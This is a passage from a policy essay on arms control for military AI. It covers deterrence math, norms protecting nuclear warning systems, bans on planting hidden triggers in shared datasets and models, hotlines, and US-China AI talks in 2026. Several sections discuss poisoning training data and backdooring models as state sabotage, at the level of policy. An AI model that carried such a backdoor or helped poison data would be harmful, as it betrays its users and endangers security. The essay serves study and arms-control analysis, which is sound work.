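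A high cost can make up for poor detection. Suppose a state would gain $G$ from secretly tampering with a rival's software and lose $C$ if the rival caught it. It does better by holding back when the chance of detection is above

$$q^* = \frac{G}{C}$$

If a state gains 40 points by tampering with a rival's targeting software and loses 80 if exposed, it holds back only if it expects to be caught more than half the time. Tampering with nuclear warning software might gain it only 5 points, because a blinded or frightened nuclear rival also endangers the attacker, and exposure might lose it 100. A chance of detection just above 5 percent would then deter the state.

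False alarms can also destroy a norm. An army that mistakes about ten ordinary software faults a year for attacks will see about ten apparent breaches a year even if its rivals keep every promise. If it retaliates in kind each time, the norm will collapse.

None of the four kinds of agreement compared here meets every condition:

| Proposal | Shared interest | Can states define the object? | Would a victim detect a breach? | Cost of a breach |
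|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave nuclear warning and command alone | Strong | Partly; much of the equipment also serves conventional forces | Often not | Very high |
| Don't poison widely shared civilian data and models | Moderate | Yes for hidden triggers, no for slanted text | Sometimes, because outsiders can look too | Mainly commercial and diplomatic |
| Don't attack any military decision system | Weak | No | Often not | Low once a war has begun |
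| Hotlines, notifications and agreed safeguards | Strong | Only what counts as an incident | Silence is visible, lying often isn't | Low, but cheating gains little |

### Nuclear warning and command

States have the strongest shared interest in protecting nuclear systems, since an attacker could suffer a nuclear strike if its victim misjudged the interference. In 2020 James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment recommended that, in the near term, states hold back unilaterally from risky cyber operations and agree norms of behaviour. He worried that a victim could mistake spying for sabotage or blame its main rival for a third party's intrusion, and that malicious software could spread by accident from conventional networks to nuclear ones. A promise between two rivals could not stop a third party, and it would reduce the danger from spying only if it covered espionage, which their intelligence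 agencies would be reluctant to give up.

Washington and Moscow have made related commitments before. In a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, they promised to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile warning systems if this could create a risk of nuclear war between them. Their 1972 treaty on missile defences forbade interference with the satellites and other technical means that each used to check the other's compliance. New START, the last treaty limiting their nuclear arsenals, contained a similar clause, which lapsed when the treaty expired in February 2026. The 1971 agreement has no end date and may be the closest thing to an existing rule on tampering with warning systems. But it does not forbid interference, and China is not a party to it.

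These agreements named a function, such as missile warning, without requiring either side to reveal how its equipment worked. A new norm could do the same, but entanglement would complicate it. Protecting a warning satellite that conventional forces also use would shield part of the owner's conventional war effort, but without that protection the owner could lose its nuclear warning in a conventional war.

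States could exchange lists of protected systems. CNAS considers a comparable idea, marking autonomous vehicles to show how much they do without a human, and warns that such signals work only if states have strong reasons to be truthful. An armed force would be tempted to put its targeting software on a list of nuclear systems, and a dishonest rival could use a truthful list to find targets. A partial remedy would be to protect only systems that are not used for conventional targeting. This would give armed forces a reason to separate nuclear systems from conventional targeting, though at some expense.

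The main objection is that states would give up a militarily valuable option. In the war games that included a cyber weapon against nuclear command, most teams that had the weapon used it once the crisis grew intense. A state that plans to limit the damage of a nuclear war by blocking the enemy's launch orders would have to abandon that plan, and it could not check that its rival had done the same.

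CSET avoids the problem of verification by making a more modest proposal. It urges the United States to commit to restraint in operations that target AI systems where the escalation risks are significant, and to encourage China to take similar precautions. Washington could act on this alone, for example by requiring the president's approval for any operation that might affect a warning network. But each government would decide whether the risks of its own operations were "significant", and the people who planned an operation would be the least likely to think it dangerous.

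### Data and models in common use

In 2017 Tim Maurer, Ariel Levite and George Perkovich, also at the Carnegie Endowment, proposed that states promise not to manipulate the integrity of financial institutions' data. They reasoned that banks everywhere depend on one another's records, so a state that corrupted those records would probably hurt its own economy. Much of this reasoning also applies to the public datasets and open models that developers worldwide build on, because an attacker who poisons a popular dataset may later corrupt models in their own country.

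Dependence on shared models is also now mutual. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么* (2026) ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?"), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that American models handled 76 percent of traffic in September 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers use many companies' models. A year later Chinese models were handling 61.2 trillion tokens a week, about three times the American total. OpenRouter's customers may be unusually sensitive to price, and they are not the whole market. But Chinese companies would now lose a lot of foreign business if a leading Chinese model were proven to have a backdoor, just as American companies would if an American model were.

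Defining what counts as an attack is harder than defining which systems are protected. The Pravda network floods the web with pro-Kremlin articles, and Moscow would call this publishing. Any rule broad enough to forbid it would also cover ordinary propaganda, which no major power will give up. A narrower promise not to plant hidden triggers in public datasets, models or software tools looks more workable. Nobody plants a trigger that makes a model misbehave on cue to express an opinion, though a researcher might plant one as an experiment.

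Outsiders could help police such a promise. University researchers and security companies can download a public dataset and search it, which they can't do with an army's files. Existing scanners would miss a lot of tampering, but a state that planted a trigger in a dataset that thousands of people study would run a higher risk of exposure than one that bribed a single military contractor.

The narrow promise would leave Major Conti's preferred operation mostly unaffected, because that operation targets the training data of military AI. The promise might also conflict with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which relies on states being willing to sabotage a rival's most advanced AI projects. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) counts that regime as a prominent example of arms control. A government that wanted to keep the option of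 sabotage would insist on an exception for private models still in training, some of which later go into military systems.

### Every military decision system

A promise not to attack any decision-support system would protect the most, but states are least likely to agree to it. They would struggle from the start to define an attack. A tank crew that repaints its vehicle to fool a classifier has attacked an AI system in one sense and used camouflage in another. Armies won't give up camouflage and have little reason to, since it is legal.

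States have less shared interest in such an agreement when one relies on AI more than the other. For example, decision software might raise one army's effectiveness from 100 to 130 and its rival's from 100 to 110. If neither attacks the other's software, the first army leads by 130 to 110. If both attack and cancel the software's benefits, they are level at 100, so the rival does better without the agreement. The United States, which relies heavily on Maven, would find it hard to persuade an opponent in this position that restraint would benefit both.

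States would also have reasons to break the promise in wartime. CNAS gives the example of submarines in the First World War. Older rules on stopping and searching merchant ships would have required submarines to surface, where they were easy to sink, and attempts to regulate them failed. A commander whose troops are dying because of an enemy's target list would face similar pressure. There is also a humane argument for breaking the promise, because freezing the software may kill fewer people than bombing the headquarters that uses it.

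States could limit the promise to peacetime, when discovery of an attack is most likely to start a war. But training data is easiest to poison long before a conflict, so a peacetime ban would forbid nearly all data poisoning, and states that value the technique would have reason to reject the ban.

Fujimoto and Benz's most developed objection is that compliance would be hard to verify. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. An expert from either side could take that measurement and check it against an objective standard. No such measurement exists for AI, and Fujimoto and Benz think research into the inner workings of models is too immature to produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

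Their discussion concerns limits on military AI, but a ban on attacking these systems would be at least as hard to verify. CNAS points out that other countries can observe how an autonomous ship behaves even if they can't read its code. In a hidden attack on a database, they could see neither the behavior nor the code. Inspectors would have to examine the tools and plans of each side's hacking units, and no government is likely to allow that.

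### Asking, notifying and testing

Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps, such as notifications or hotlines, that make rivals less likely to misread each other but don't limit their weapons. Fujimoto and Benz think formal arms control for AI may be premature and suggest these measures as a nearer-term option, partly because private companies lead AI development and the technology changes faster than diplomats negotiate.

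The measures suggested in CNAS's study include talks between armed forces, a code of conduct, common testing standards, and an agreement on incidents involving autonomous vehicles. The last would be modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies accepted rules on dangerous manoeuvres and a regular procedure for discussing them. CNAS offered its measures as ideas for discussion and did not propose one specifically for attacks on decision systems. Puscas did not propose one either in *AI and International Security*, a 2023 study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. Puscas mapped the risks that future measures should address and deliberately left the measures to later talks. The study treats deliberate attacks on AI as a separate category and divides them into attacks on confidentiality, integrity and availability, which are roughly theft,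 falsification and denial of service. Governments could use the same three words in a notification without revealing which system was affected.

A hotline for suspected interference would let a victim ask before it acted. In the border case, suppose the army finds the backdoor and thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the neighbour planted it. It calls, and the neighbour denies everything. An innocent neighbour would always deny it, and a guilty one would do so perhaps nine times in ten, so the army's estimate falls only to

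$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.9}{0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 1} \approx 68 \text{ percent.}$$

The call has achieved almost nothing. Suppose the neighbour instead offers to do something an attacker would hate to do, such as ground the bombers at its border airfields for three days. If an innocent neighbour would do this six times in ten and a guilty one once in ten, the estimated chance of guilt falls to 28 percent. A hotline is useful mainly for arranging such gestures quickly, and the two sides would do well to agree on a list of them beforehand.

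Since 2013, the United States and Russia have had a channel for messages about cyber incidents, run through the centres that already exchanged messages about nuclear missiles. The Obama administration used the channel in the autumn of 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering with the presidential election. Russia received the message, but the channel provided no way to establish whether Russia was responsible or to make Russia stop.

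A state that complains about an attack also reveals that the attack worked, which the attacker often can't find out by itself, and that the victim has discovered it. So armed forces would probably stay silent about compromised targeting software. They have more reason to speak up about warning software, where a misunderstanding by the attacker could kill them.

Agreed safeguards raise a different worry. CNAS warns that a country that helps its rivals test their military AI may end up improving it. A state benefits when a rival's nuclear warning system becomes harder to fool, whether by a third party or by a flock of birds, but is worse off when a rival's targeting software becomes harder to fool. Exchanges on testing could therefore begin with warning systems and cover general methods rather than the systems themselves. CSET also recommends international work on safeguards and asks Washington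 to explain which ones it uses.

Measures like these often fail to prevent confrontations. CNAS notes that incidents between American and Chinese ships and aircraft continued after agreements in 1998 and 2014. India and China had a series of measures for their disputed border and still clashed there in 2020. But both sides generally avoided firearms, as earlier agreements required, which probably limited the number of deaths.

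### The record of the cyber norms

The closest test of restraint in this field began in 2015, when a UN group of government experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for behaviour in cyberspace. Under one, states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure. Under another, they should protect the supply chain for computer products and prevent the use of harmful hidden functions, which would plausibly include a backdoor in a commercial AI model. The General Assembly then called on all members to be guided by the norms.

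Five months after the experts finished, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Other governments could cite the norms to condemn it, but the norms set no penalty and do not specifically cover military decision systems.

CNAS blames the weak record of cyber norms on disagreement over basic definitions, some countries' wish to avoid limits, and the lack of a clear shared interest among the United States, China and Russia. It adds that several rival negotiations on codes of conduct had run at the same time without much success.

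A narrower promise did somewhat better for a while. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for its own firms. The security company FireEye reported the next year that intrusions by Chinese groups had dropped sharply. But the drop had begun in mid-2014, so the agreement can't explain all of it, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. FireEye could count intrusions because it worked inside the victims' networks. No outside company has similar access to the world's military decision systems, so even a short-lived drop in attacks on them would be hard to detect.

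### Official talks in late 2026

Most official texts on military AI concern how a state should build and use its own systems. Under the political declaration that the United States launched in 2023, states should test their systems rigorously and be able to switch off any that misbehave. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. An early version included human control over nuclear use, but the final text does not.

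The REAIM summits, on responsible AI in the military domain, have lost support among the major powers. About 60 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a blueprint in Seoul in 2024. In Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and neither the United States nor China did. The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on military AI in December 2024. A year later it passed another on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, with the United States, Russia, Britain and France voting against. None of these texts prohibits attacking another state's AI.

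The UN's most active talks in this area deal with autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* shows broad support for action. Talks in November 2026 produced a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's article of the same title (2026) attributes the watered-down result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and says it leaves open whether the measures will be binding. Software that only recommends targets falls largely outside that debate. Another UN draft, which a committee approved by 79 votes to 57 in November, covers only non-military uses, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*.

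The United States and China have gone further bilaterally, agreeing at a Washington summit in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and create a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). China's foreign ministry also said the two militaries would sign a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported.

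A mistake by an AI system may have helped bring this about. According to a CNN report of 18 September, relayed by Huxiu, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to process intelligence on a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The software reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board it when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter. Neither government has linked the episode to the new channel, though Huxiu notes that talks opened two days after CNN's story. By this account nobody had attacked the software, but a rival that wanted the two countries to clash could have tried to plant the same falsehood.

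It is unclear whether the channel would handle suspected attacks. It will cover serious incidents involving each country's own advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. That description fits an escaped AI agent better than a suspected attempt to poison an army's data. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Huxiu reports that the two sides had not settled who decides when an incident is a serious threat to national security, and that China opposes letting one side define it alone.

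The two governments also describe the channel differently. In statements quoted by ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House, which now calls AI "super intelligence", refers to "SI incidents", while the Chinese government refers to "AI incidents". This may be only a difference in vocabulary, but Liu argues in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that the two governments meant different things by "strategic stability" when they agreed to it in May.

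The US-China AI dialogue is also awkwardly placed. The first one took place within the economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads for the United States. An officer who suspects interference with warning software would have to choose between a channel that grew out of trade talks and a military one whose published description doesn't mention AI. Adding a sentence to the planned memorandum that names suspected interference as a reason to call could fix this.

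When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed, according to Bessent, that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is wider than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which concerned the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Bessent mentioned other safeguards without naming them, and his account includes no promise not to interfere with the other side's systems. Like the earlier nuclear pledges, the agreement would do little against corrupted data. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the main unfinished business.
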